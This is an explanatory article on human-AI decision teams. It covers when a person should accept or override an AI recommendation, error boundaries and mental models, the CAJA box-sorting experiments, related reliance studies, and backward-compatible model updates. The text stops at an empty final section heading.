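# When AI recommends and a person decides: complementary strengths, and whether people can tell that the AI is the better judge

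## How a team works when AI recommends and a person decides

In an AI-advised decision, an AI system recommends an answer and a person accepts or overrides it. For example, a navigation app proposes a route from live traffic data, and the driver either follows it or takes another. On most evenings the app is the better guide, because it uses the speeds of thousands of phones while the driver sees only the cars in front. But on the evening of a street market that is missing from the map, a driver who lives nearby is the better guide. To do better than always following the app or always ignoring it, the driver has to tell these two kinds of evening apart.

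Hospitals, courts, banks and recruiters use the same arrangement for more important decisions. In a standard research example, a doctor must decide whether to place a patient in a costly special outpatient programme. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) estimates from the patient's record whether the patient is likely to return to hospital within 30 days. It then recommends for or against the programme, and the doctor makes the final decision.

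### The four-step cycle

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe such a team as repeating one cycle, case after case:

1. A case arrives, such as a patient's record. Call it *x*.
2. The AI recommends an action, *h*(*x*), which may be mistaken.
3. The person makes the decision.
4. The outcome returns as a reward. Its size depends on what the person did, on what would have been best (which nobody knew at the time), and on costs such as the time the decision took.

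The team's performance is the sum of the rewards over all the cycles. Time affects that sum, so a faster AI can be worth having even if it is no more accurate than the person. The model also assumes that the person either trusts the recommendation and takes it, or discards it. They cannot move partway towards it, as an estate agent might with a suggested price.

In step four, the person can learn when to trust the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, found that teams did relatively better in studies that gave outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the correct answer after deciding. Outside the laboratory, this feedback is often slow or incomplete. A hospital finds out within a month whether a patient has come back. But if the doctor put the patient in the programme and the patient stayed well, nobody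 finds out whether the programme was needed.

According to *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), this arrangement assumes that the AI is more accurate, faster or cheaper than the person on some cases, and that the person can recognise which cases those are. Developers can check the claim about accuracy by running the AI on old cases with known answers, but they can't establish whether the person recognises the right cases by testing the AI alone.

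An AI's *error boundary* separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. Formally, it is a function that takes a case and the AI's recommendation for it, and returns "true" if the recommendation is right and "false" if it is wrong. (The better-known decision boundary would instead separate the patients the hospital classifier recommends for the programme from those it doesn't.) A person's *mental model* of the AI is what that person believes about where it is right and where it errs. The doctor can build this model only from features the doctor can see, which may differ from the features the classifier uses.

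When the person's mental model does not match the AI's error boundary, the person makes one of two mistakes: accepting a wrong recommendation (*over-reliance*) or rejecting a right one (*under-reliance*). The same doctor can do both, trusting the classifier too much on one sort of patient and too little on another.

### Why either side may be the better judge

When an AI recommends and a person decides, the arrangement needs the AI to be better on some cases and the person on others. If the AI were at least as good on every case, the sensible policy would be to accept every recommendation, and nobody would need to recognise which was the better judge. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) traces these differences in strength to information, capabilities and the structure of errors.

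The person and the AI may each have information the other lacks. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take the prescribed tablets, a fact missing from the electronic record. The classifier may have the latest test results and the past week's trend, which the doctor hasn't looked at. The American psychologist Paul Meehl, who generally favoured formulas over clinicians' judgement, gave the classic example of a person knowing a decisive fact. Suppose an excellent formula predicts, with high probability, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Somebody who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should still ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

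Researchers still call these "broken-leg" cases. They are the best argument for leaving a person in charge, but a person who expects to find such exceptions will also find some that aren't there. To a doctor, overriding the classifier because a patient "seems the resilient type" feels much the same as overriding it because of a fact missing from the record. Campagner and colleagues account for this in their formal condition for a good team, which requires the person to spot real exceptions more often than they invent them.

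The best way for a person and an AI to work together depends partly on how much information they share. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) simulated a human and a machine that each learned a rule by linear regression, from sets of features that overlapped to varying degrees. As the overlap grew, combining both judgements on the same case helped less, and dividing the cases between them helped more. Similarly, two people who have read the same file gain less from pooling what they know than two who have read different halves of it.

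A person and an AI can have different capabilities even when they have the same information. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) treats this "capability asymmetry" as a source of joint gains separate from differences in information. For example, a radiologist and an image classifier may be given the same scan, but the classifier computes its answer from fine-grained measurements of the image, while the radiologist uses a looser mixture of visible signs, rules of thumb and experience.

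These differences matter for the team only if they lead to different mistakes. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measure this by the correlation between the two sides' errors, which is high when both tend to fail on the same cases. Their example is two radiologists who trained at the same institution and share its diagnostic habits. Each may be quite good, but a second opinion from the other adds little, because they will mostly misread the same scans. The same is true of a doctor and an AI with shared blind spots.

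### One hundred yes-or-no cases

For example, suppose that the person and the AI, each working alone, would answer 100 yes-or-no cases as follows.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI right** | 60 | 20 |
| **AI wrong** | 10 | 10 |

The AI alone scores 80 and the person alone scores 70. At least one of them is right on 90 of the cases, so a team that always picked the right side would score 90. This score is called the *oracle ceiling* because reaching it would take an oracle who always knows whom to believe.

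The AI and the person give the same answer on 70 cases (60 where both are right, 10 where both are wrong). Suppose the person always keeps a shared answer. The team's accuracy then depends on how the person decides the 30 cases where they disagree. Because the question is yes-or-no, exactly one of them is right in each of these cases. The AI is right in 20 and the person in 10.

Now start from a person who accepts everything. The team scores 80, the same as the AI. Each override of a wrong recommendation adds one point, and each override of a right recommendation takes one away. So

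team score = 80 + right overrides − wrong overrides.

Right overrides can number at most 10 and wrong ones at most 20. The team beats the AI only if the person's overrides are right more often than they are wrong. Campagner and colleagues prove the general version: where the AI is the more accurate side and the person never departs from an answer on which both agree, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the team to beat both members. (They go on to compare it with data from doctors.)

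The condition is harder to meet than it looks. In this example, the person is right in only 10 of the 30 cases where they disagree with the AI. If they follow their own opinion every time, they make 10 right overrides and 20 wrong ones and end up with 70 correct decisions, the same as without the AI. To do better than the AI, they have to choose a subset of these disagreements in which they are right more than half the time. The subset can be small. Three overrides, two of them right, would give 81 correct decisions, compared with the AI's 80.

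Here is how several people with the same underlying ability would fare.

| What the person does in disagreements | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Team score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Always keeps their own answer | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| Overrides selectively and well | 7 | 3 | 84 |
| Overrides selectively and badly | 2 | 16 | 66 |

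The coin-tosser reaches 75, which is better than the person's own 70 but worse than they would have done by accepting every recommendation unread. This result is *augmentation*, meaning that the person does better with the AI than without it. Only the selective and skilful person, at 84, reaches *complementarity*, which some researchers call synergy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, define it as team accuracy above that of either the human or the AI working alone. The two results are easy to confuse, and a headline that doctors "improve with AI" normally reports augmentation.

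In this example, the skilful person's three wrong overrides are under-reliance. The 13 cases of over-reliance are three in which the person gave up a right answer and 10 in which the person and the AI were both wrong. It seems harsh to blame the person for those 10, since their own judgement gave them no reason to object. Campagner and colleagues therefore classify shared errors separately and reserve "detrimental over-reliance" for people who started out right and switched to the AI's wrong answer.

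How much a team can gain depends on how many errors the AI and the person share. Suppose the AI is still right on 80 of the 100 cases and the person on 70. If their errors were statistically independent, both would be wrong on 6 cases (30% of 20%), and the ceiling would be 94. In the example they share 10 errors, a correlation of about 0.22, and the ceiling is 90. If the person also got all 20 of the AI's errors wrong, the correlation would be about 0.76 and the ceiling would be 80. The person could then never be right to override the AI, so the best policy would be to accept every recommendation. Each side's accuracy is the same in all three scenarios, so you can't tell from the two accuracy figures alone whether a team has anything to gain.

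*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result for overlapping information. In its model, the person sometimes misuses the AI's advice, so the advice helps only when the AI's capability is above a certain level. Above a second, higher level, the AI would do better alone. Complementarity, where the team beats both the person and the AI, is possible only between these levels. When the person and the AI have little information in common, even a weak AI helps, and complementarity is possible at any capability below the second level. As the overlap grows, the first level rises and the second falls.

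The ceiling of 90 holds when a person chooses between two existing answers. The AI's answer might instead prompt the person to think again and discover that both were wrong. If there are more than two possible answers, discussion might lead to one that neither side had proposed. Guo and colleagues exclude such deliberation from their bounds for this reason. Relying on deliberation to exceed the ceiling would be unwise, though, because a person has less reason to reconsider when the AI agrees with them.

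Complementarity also doesn't guarantee that a team is good or worth using. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that two very poor judges can achieve it by being slightly less poor together, and that the usual measure ignores both the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it. If a team scores 81 and the AI alone scores 80, but each decision takes the person ten minutes, a hospital might reasonably prefer the AI alone. A team that does worse than the AI may still do better than the doctor who would otherwise have decided alone. Complementarity is hard to achieve, too. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

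### Three ways to recognise the better judge

A reader of the table of 100 cases can see who was right, but the person deciding can't. Ferrario and colleagues stress that researchers can measure complementarity only afterwards, against the true answers, so a doctor can't tell from the team's good record whom to believe about the next patient. The doctor needs some sign that is available at the time, and there are broadly three places to look for one.

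One is *confidence*. If the person is barely more than 50% sure and the AI reports 95%, the person might accept the AI's recommendation; with the figures reversed, the person might override it. This works to the extent that each side is more confident when right than when wrong, a property psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. In the example, always siding with the AI gives the right answer in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so following the more confident side helps only if it gives the right answer in more than 20. A confidence signal that is right in 60% of disagreements is informative, but following it would still lower the team's score from 80 to 78.

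*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) warns that users may treat fluent output as reliable evidence that an answer is correct. A language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so a reader who judges the AI's confidence by its prose may be comparing their own real doubt with the AI's writing style.

Another way is to *check the particular answer*. A lawyer can look up a case that an AI cites, and a programmer can run the code. Checking doesn't require knowing the AI's track record or estimating anyone's confidence, and when an easy and decisive check exists, there seems to be little reason to use another method. But often no such check exists. On the day of discharge, the doctor can't verify a prediction that a patient will be back within the month. An explanation from the AI may give the doctor something to inspect, but Bansal and colleagues note in *Beyond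 Accuracy* that inspecting it can take as long as solving the task from scratch.

The remaining way is to *know in advance where the AI errs*, which requires an accurate mental model of its error boundary. A doctor might have learned that the classifier is wrong for older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure, but reliable for everyone else. That doctor can accept most recommendations quickly and save their effort for the patients who need it. The driver who knows that the app's map leaves out street markets has the same kind of knowledge. People need it to justify overriding the AI because of a private fact, such as a broken leg, since they have to know that the formula didn't already include that fact.

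People usually get this knowledge from experience with the AI's past successes and failures. They see a limited number of cases and remember fewer, and the pattern they are trying to learn may be complicated or depend on features they can't see. To test whether people can learn it, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which players could earn a high score only by learning where the AI fails. On average, the players got better at this with practice.

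## A game that tests whether people learn where an AI errs

The game, CAJA, runs in a web browser and puts the player in charge of an assembly line. Boxes arrive one at a time, and each is either defective or not. An AI named Marvin recommends a label. The player can accept the recommendation or click "Compute", which always gives the right label but earns no money. The player then sees the reward for that round.

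Bansal and colleagues used CAJA in both of their 2019 papers, *Beyond Accuracy* and *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Bansal reports both studies again in a 2021 dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, and explains why the studies didn't use real doctors or judges. In a real workplace, researchers have little control over how well the AI performs, and the results may mostly reflect each professional's experience.

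CAJA removes professional skill as a factor. The player sees features such as a box's colour, shape and size, while Marvin also has information about the contents. The software assigns the true labels at random, so a box's appearance gives no clue to whether it is defective, and players don't get better at inspecting boxes with practice. But Marvin's errors follow a pattern. For one player, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square box and right about all the others. For another, the pattern might be red circles. Bansal and colleagues varied the colours and shapes because some features are easier to notice than others.

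Marvin gives no confidence score, and the player can check an answer only by clicking Compute and giving up the reward. This leaves the player with only one of the three ways to recognise the better judge, which is to know in advance where the AI errs.

### How the payoffs work

The payoffs, in cents per box, are as follows.

| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Accept** | +4 | −16 |
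| **Compute** | 0 | 0 |

One wrong acceptance cancels the earnings from four right ones. Bansal and colleagues made the penalty large to imitate decisions in which a mistake does much more harm than a correct answer does good.

Suppose that Marvin has a probability *p* of being right about a particular box. Accepting then earns, on average,

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents.

This is zero when *p* is 0.8, so a player should accept only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right about the box, and click Compute otherwise.

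In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Marvin starts out right on about 80% of boxes, and the researchers told players this figure along with the payoffs. Over 100 boxes, a player who always accepts can expect to gain 80 × 4 cents and lose 20 × 16 cents, for a net of zero. A player who always clicks Compute also earns nothing, and a player who tosses a coin earns nothing on average. A player who knows Marvin's error boundary perfectly accepts the 80 right recommendations, clicks Compute for the other 20, and earns $3.20.

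The score differs from accuracy because a player who clicks Compute every time labels all 100 boxes correctly but earns nothing, like a doctor who never makes a mistake but spends an hour on every routine case. Marvin and the player each earn zero alone, so a player who consistently earns more than zero has achieved a kind of complementarity.

### Who played, and whose scores counted

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them about $20 an hour on average. To exclude people who clicked without trying, they discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players, which left about 19 per version.

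This filter could make players look as if they had learned something when they hadn't. Suppose every player accepted half of Marvin's recommendations at random. Their expected score would be zero, but their actual scores over 100 rounds would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 57 cents. Dropping the lowest quarter would raise the average of the rest to about 24 cents.

However, the filter is too weak to explain the main results. In the versions with one simple error pattern and three to six visible features, Bansal plots average scores of roughly $0.70 to $1.40 for the last 50 rounds alone, in which perfect play would earn $1.60. A more serious worry is that the filter removes not only careless players but also some honest ones who scored badly because they never worked out the pattern. The results therefore probably make learning look easier than it was, especially in the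 harder versions.

### How one player learned about small circles

Most players learned where Marvin errs. For each round, Bansal and colleagues calculated the difference between what an all-knowing player would have earned and what real players earned on average. The gap shrank as the game went on, and for most players it fell to zero. Early on, it was widest in rounds where Marvin was wrong, because accepting a wrong label costs 16 cents, while clicking Compute needlessly gives up only 4.

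*Beyond Accuracy* follows one worker through 100 rounds. The boxes had three visible features, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle, whatever its colour. The researchers infer the worker's beliefs from the clicks, and the story goes roughly like this:

1. The worker accepts Marvin's label for a small red circle, loses 16 cents, and starts to override Marvin on small red circles.
2. The worker extends the rule to red circles in general. This is wrong in two ways, since Marvin is right about large red circles and wrong about small blue ones.
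3. Small blue circles come as a surprise. The worker accepts Marvin's label for several of them and loses money each time.
4. The worker learns to override Marvin on small blue circles too.
5. A small red circle comes round again and the worker accepts it, forgetting or doubting the first lesson. After this last mistake, the worker overrides Marvin on all small circles and plays perfectly from then on.

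Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45. The worker took dozens of rounds to find the true rule, even though it has only two words, "small" and "circle", and the worker received feedback after every decision.

Bansal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake in a partly correct mental model. An *over-fitted* model is too narrow, as when the worker distrusted Marvin on small red circles but still trusted it on small blue ones. An *over-generalised* model is too broad. A player who distrusted Marvin on all small shapes would avoid every loss but give up 4 cents on each small square. With these payoffs, a player does better with an over-generalised model, which misses some rewards but avoids the penalties. The same would be true for a doctor if a second look took little effort and a missed diagnosis did serious harm.

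*Updates in Human-AI Teams* also asked players to describe when they thought Marvin was wrong. The researchers sorted the answers into correct, partly correct, unsure and wrong, without looking at the scores. Over games of 150 rounds, players with a correct description earned the most, followed by those with a partly correct one. The unsure and wrong groups earned the least.

This is unsurprising, since knowledge of Marvin's errors is the only thing the game rewards. But the result shows that many of the successful players could put their knowledge into words, and weren't relying only on a vague feeling about certain boxes. It doesn't show how much a better mental model would have raised any one person's score, because an attentive player is likely both to describe the pattern well and to make fewer careless clicks.

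### Which error patterns are harder to learn

The researchers then changed the pattern and the boxes to see what made learning harder. They looked at three properties, which they call parsimony, stochasticity and task dimensionality.

An error boundary has high *parsimony* if a simple rule describes it. Rules in CAJA are built from *literals*, which each specify the value of one feature, such as "blue". Literals joined with "and" form a *conjunction*, such as "blue and square", and more complicated rules join several conjunctions with "or". The hospital classifier fails on older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure, so the rule for its errors has two conjunctions of two literals each. A classifier that fails only on older patients with high blood pressure has a more parsimonious error boundary, because its rule has just one conjunction.

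Players earned more when Marvin's errors followed one conjunction, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". One would expect this, since players had two separate patterns to discover in the second case.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, with one conjunction and a fixed number of visible features, players earned more as the rule gained literals. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a shorter workshop paper (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), states the opposite, that boundaries with fewer literals are easier to learn. *Beyond Accuracy* attributes the higher scores to the errors becoming more specific. If Marvin is wrong only about boxes that are small, blue and square, and size, colour and shape are all the player can see, then every error involves the same kind of box, and the player can remember it. A longer rule also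 covers fewer boxes, so unless the game kept Marvin's overall accuracy constant, players with longer rules met fewer errors, which could also explain their higher scores. In either case, the length of a rule is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn, since an extra "or" made the game harder while an extra "and" went with higher scores.

*Task dimensionality* is the number of features that describe each case. A doctor who sees a patient's age, weight and blood pressure has three features to consider. Scores generally fell when the boxes had more visible features, even when the rule stayed equally simple.

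If every feature has two possible values, there are 12 possible rules of the form "small and circle" with three features, and 60 with six. More features also give the player fewer chances to see the same kind of box twice. With three features, small circles come in two kinds (red and blue, say), and if Marvin makes 20 errors in 100 rounds, each kind turns up about ten times. With six features, small circles come in 16 kinds, and most of them turn up once or twice. The worker in the example could do fairly well by memorising the two kinds of box. With six features that approach hardly works, and the player has to realise that four of the features are irrelevant.

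Giving an AI more information about each case usually makes it more accurate, but if users also see the extra features, they may find it harder to work out when it fails. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers weigh the gain in accuracy from each added feature against the damage to people's mental models of the AI.

*Stochasticity* is the degree to which errors depart from a clean rule. If a classifier is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and always right about everyone else, its error boundary is non-stochastic. If it is wrong about only 90% of those patients, the boundary is more stochastic, so a doctor who knows the rule still can't be sure whether the classifier is wrong about the next one.

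An AI's error boundary may be stochastic because nobody can fully predict the outcome, or because its developers chose a simple model that gets some borderline cases wrong. It may also look stochastic to a person who can't see what the errors depend on. If the AI fails whenever a certain laboratory value is high, a doctor without access to that value will see the AI fail on some patients and succeed on others who seem just like them.

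### When errors occur on both sides of the boundary

Bansal and colleagues tested stochasticity by varying the chances that Marvin errs on boxes that fit the rule and on boxes that don't. These chances and the payoffs determine the average value of accepting each kind of box.

| Error rate, boxes that fit the rule | Error rate, other boxes | Value of accepting a box that fits | Value of accepting another box |
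| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In every row, the best policy is to click Compute for boxes that fit the rule and accept Marvin's label for the rest.

In the first three versions, where Marvin never erred outside the rule, the share of players choosing the best action rose over time towards 100%. Learning was harder when the errors were less regular. For example, Bansal and colleagues point out that the 70% version had more rounds in which Marvin was right and fewer than half of the players trusted it. Some of this distrust may have been sensible, because players could not foresee when Marvin would be right about a box that fit the rule, and accepting such boxes lost 10 cents on average.

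Players did much worse in the fourth version. The share choosing the best action stayed close to 50% throughout the game. The researchers conclude that people find it hard to learn a boundary with errors on both sides.

That may be true, but the payoffs offer another explanation. When Marvin is right about 85% of the boxes outside the rule, accepting one earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. So a player who got fed up with unpredictable losses and clicked Compute every time gave up only about a cent per box. If 80 of the 100 boxes were outside the rule, perfect play would have earned 80 cents, compared with $3.20 when Marvin's errors follow the rule exactly. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* divides each score by the best possible score, and the version with errors on both sides still comes out far behind. Dividing the scores corrects for the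 smaller prize, but not for players having less reason to try for it.

Players also had less to learn from. With the same split of 80 and 20 boxes, Marvin would make about 17 errors inside the rule and 12 outside it, so two in five errors would not fit the true pattern. To justify accepting the boxes outside the rule, a player had to establish that Marvin was right about more than 80% of them. Telling 85% from 80% with reasonable confidence takes around 200 observations, twice as many boxes as the game contained, so even a player who recorded and analyzed every result might have ended the game unsure whether to accept.

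The poor results therefore have at least three possible causes: people may be bad at learning noisy patterns, they may not have cared about a cent, or they may have lacked the evidence. Paying 8 cents for each correct acceptance would help to separate these causes, because it would raise the value of accepting a box outside the rule to 4.4 cents without changing the noise. If players still chose no better than chance, the size of the reward would no longer be a good explanation.

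### A predictable AI against a more accurate one

*Beyond Accuracy* concludes that developers should choose AI systems partly by how easily people can learn when the systems err. If two systems are about equally accurate, the one with the less stochastic error boundary is the better choice. The paper also argues that it is often worth giving up a little accuracy for errors that people can anticipate.

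The payoffs in CAJA can be used to calculate how much more accurate an AI with random errors must be to match one whose errors people can learn to predict. A player who has learned the error pattern of an 80%-accurate Marvin earns $3.20 per 100 boxes. If Marvin were right about 85% of boxes but its errors were random, the best strategy would be to accept every recommendation, which would earn the player $1.00. Marvin would have to be 96% accurate for that strategy to earn $3.20, or 90% accurate if the penalty for each wrong acceptance were only 4 cents.

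These figures leave out the money players lose while learning, and they depend on Compute being available and always right. The person needs a reliable fallback when the AI fails, because knowing that the AI is probably wrong is of little use to someone who can't find the right answer either.

These aims can also conflict. An error boundary may become more stochastic as it gets simpler, if the AI achieves that simplicity by ignoring details that matter in borderline cases. A system's errors also stay learnable only until developers change the system, which is why the researchers also tried replacing Marvin halfway through the game.

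### The comparison that players never had to make

The 2019 experiments show that people can learn an AI's errors when the errors follow a simple, regular pattern and they see the outcome of each decision immediately. Learning the pattern still takes some effort, as the worker with the small circles shows.

But the players had no skill of their own. A player in CAJA chooses between Marvin and a button that is always right, and the payoffs make accepting Marvin's recommendation worthwhile once it is 80% likely to be right. A doctor has to compare the AI with their own judgement. If the AI is right about 75% of patients of a certain kind, a doctor who would be right about 70% of them should usually accept its recommendation, and a doctor who would be right about 85% should usually rely on their own opinion. To choose well, doctors need to know their own error boundary as well as the AI's. CAJA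 tests only whether people learn the AI's, so it can't show whether they recognise that an AI is better than they are.

For the same reason, the players had no opinion of their own about whether, say, a blue square was defective. A doctor often does feel sure about a patient before seeing the AI's recommendation. The game therefore leaves out disagreements between the person and the AI, which cause some of the hardest moments in an AI-advised decision.

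Marvin also made errors unusually often, and people take longer to learn where an AI fails when its errors are rarer. If Marvin was wrong about one box in five, the worker who learned about small circles had seen around nine errors by round 45. With an AI that is 98% accurate, seeing nine errors would take about 450 cases.

### Taking the feedback away

A November 2026 experiment gives an idea of what happens without the immediate feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI chatbot for up to five minutes each and gave a final answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half of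 the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how far people would follow the chatbot, given its record.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that information, the right chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, and overall the two were about equally persuasive.

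This is in one respect a much easier problem than CAJA. The chatbot is either reliable or it isn't, so there is no pattern to find among the questions. The participants could also examine its arguments at length, and the bad chatbot had to defend false answers four times in a row. They still couldn't tell the two apart unless somebody told them the answers. However, the researchers deliberately chose hard questions. In a preliminary test, students got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. People who knew more about the subject might have noticed that the arguments were bad.

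Jones and colleagues also found that trust tended to start high and fall when the chatbot was wrong, so the feedback worked mainly by giving people a reason to stop trusting it. The losses in CAJA may well have had the same effect, since a player who starts by accepting every recommendation learns most from the 16-cent penalties.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Recent generative AI systems, which produce text, images or diagrams, have an error boundary that is much harder to describe than "small and circle". They can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find very hard, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pattern makes people less willing to rely on the AI in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

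The 577 participants, all adults in the United States, first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of increasing or decreasing complexity. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, which were the simplest diagrams for some participants and the most complex for others. Before seeing each result, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed and earned 10 cents for each correct guess.

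They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The software drew a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This way, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so the bids measure how far they are willing to rely on the AI.

Participants who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. Bids sensibly fell as errors increased, but the change was small. If participants had expected the same success rate as before and bid accordingly, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Some of the gap between these amounts and the actual bids must have other causes. For example, participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so.

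The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce the bids more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them, measured by a questionnaire before and after, did depend on which errors they had seen. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five errors also bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

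The experiment is limited as a test of whether people learn where an AI errs, because its main comparisons use average bids across all the new diagrams. A participant who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid low for those and high for complex ones, and an average could hide this pattern. The averages do show that people in this setting didn't much mind an AI whose failures were the reverse of a human's.

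Anthis and colleagues suggest that how much people rely on an AI may depend on whether its failures match what they expected beforehand and how clearly they can see the pattern. A calculator is very unlike a person, but people know what it can and can't do, so they rely on it without hesitation. The researchers propose a further experiment in which the AI fails on diagrams with an inconspicuous feature, such as unusual characters in the labels, or fails at random. This would apply CAJA's idea of stochasticity to generative AI. They expect obscure errors to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do.

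*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on mental models in human-AI teams, notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors.

A person may also know the pattern and still be unable to use it. In CAJA, anyone can see whether a box is a small circle, but somebody who has learned that a chatbot struggles with "questions that need several steps of reasoning" must first decide whether the question on the screen is one of them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) suggests that some descriptions of failures are harder than others to apply to a particular question. It proposes testing whether training about a language model's failures helps people predict its errors, instead of measuring the accuracy of the team.

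## When a more accurate update makes the team worse

Developers regularly replace one version of an AI with a more accurate one, which may fail on different cases.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a classifier to predict which patients will return to hospital. The classifier is right for 95% of patients, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly ones. The developer then installs a new classifier that is right for 98% of patients but makes mistakes on elderly ones. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps accepting its recommendations for them.

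Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients with each version and never overrides a correct recommendation. If none of the old classifier's 50 errors concern elderly patients and the doctor corrects them all, the team makes no mistakes. The new classifier makes only 20 errors, but if they all concern elderly patients and the doctor accepts every one, the team makes 20 mistakes.

Few doctors would catch every error, and the effect of the update depends on how many they used to catch. A doctor who caught only 25 of the old classifier's 50 errors made 25 mistakes per 1,000 patients, so the new classifier is an improvement even if the doctor notices none of its 20 errors. The update does harm only if the doctor used to catch more than 30 of the 50. People who had learned the most about the old AI therefore have the most to lose from such an update.

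### Replacing Marvin halfway through the game

To test this on people, Bansal and colleagues went back to CAJA, the box-sorting game in which accepting a right label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16, and clicking Compute earns nothing. Players now played 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, and the players fell into three groups:

- **Same error boundary.** Marvin made fewer errors, but the rule that described them stayed the same.
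- **Compatible error boundary.** The rule became narrower. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. A player who still clicked Compute for every blue square took no new risk and at worst missed some 4-cent rewards.
- **Incompatible error boundary.** The new rule included boxes that Marvin used to get right.

Players first learned the pattern of Marvin's errors, and their scores levelled off. The incompatible update then made scores fall, and they levelled off again once players had learned the new pattern. Because of this relearning, players whose Marvin was updated incompatibly to 85% accuracy did worse than players whose Marvin stayed at 80%. Compatible updates raised scores.

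The payoffs made this result likely. Over 75 rounds, a player who knows the error boundary perfectly earns $2.40 with the 80% Marvin and $2.55 with the 85% one. The extra accuracy is worth 15 cents to that player, but one wrong acceptance costs 16 cents. Players were unlikely to discover the new errors without accepting at least one, so even the best players could expect to earn less after the update. If the penalty had been 4 cents, they could have made three such mistakes and still earned more than before. A longer game would also have given them more time to profit from the better Marvin.

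### Counting and penalising new errors

In software engineering, an update is *backward compatible* if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply this idea to people's trust in an AI. An update is *locally compatible* with a person's mental model if the new version is right wherever the old version was right and the person trusted it. Since an AI may have thousands of users with different mental models, they also define a *globally compatible* update, which is right in every case the old version got right.

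Few updates are that good, so the researchers measure how close an update comes. If *h*₁ is the old version and *h*₂ the new one, the *compatibility score* is

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (number of cases that both *h*₁ and *h*₂ get right) ÷ (number of cases that *h*₁ gets right).

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. In the doctor's example, the old classifier was right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of those, so the score is 0.98. The team got worse despite this high score, which counts every new error equally, whether or not anyone had learned to trust the AI on such cases.

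Developers can also train for compatibility. A classifier learns by minimising a *loss*, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true answer. A common choice is the log loss, *L* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the true answer. The loss is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, and 1.20 when *p* is 0.3. It ignores the old version completely, so nothing in ordinary training favours keeping the old version's right answers. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for losing them:

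*L*c = *L* + λ*D*.

Here *D*, which they call *dissonance*, equals *L* on cases that the old version got right and zero on all others. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. Each case that the old version got right therefore counts 1 + λ times in training. If λ is 2, giving the true answer a probability of 0.3 on such a case adds 3.6 to the loss instead of 1.2.

The researchers also tried rewarding the new classifier for imitating the old one's probabilities. This worked less well because the old classifier was less accurate.

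### Recidivism, credit risk and hospital mortality

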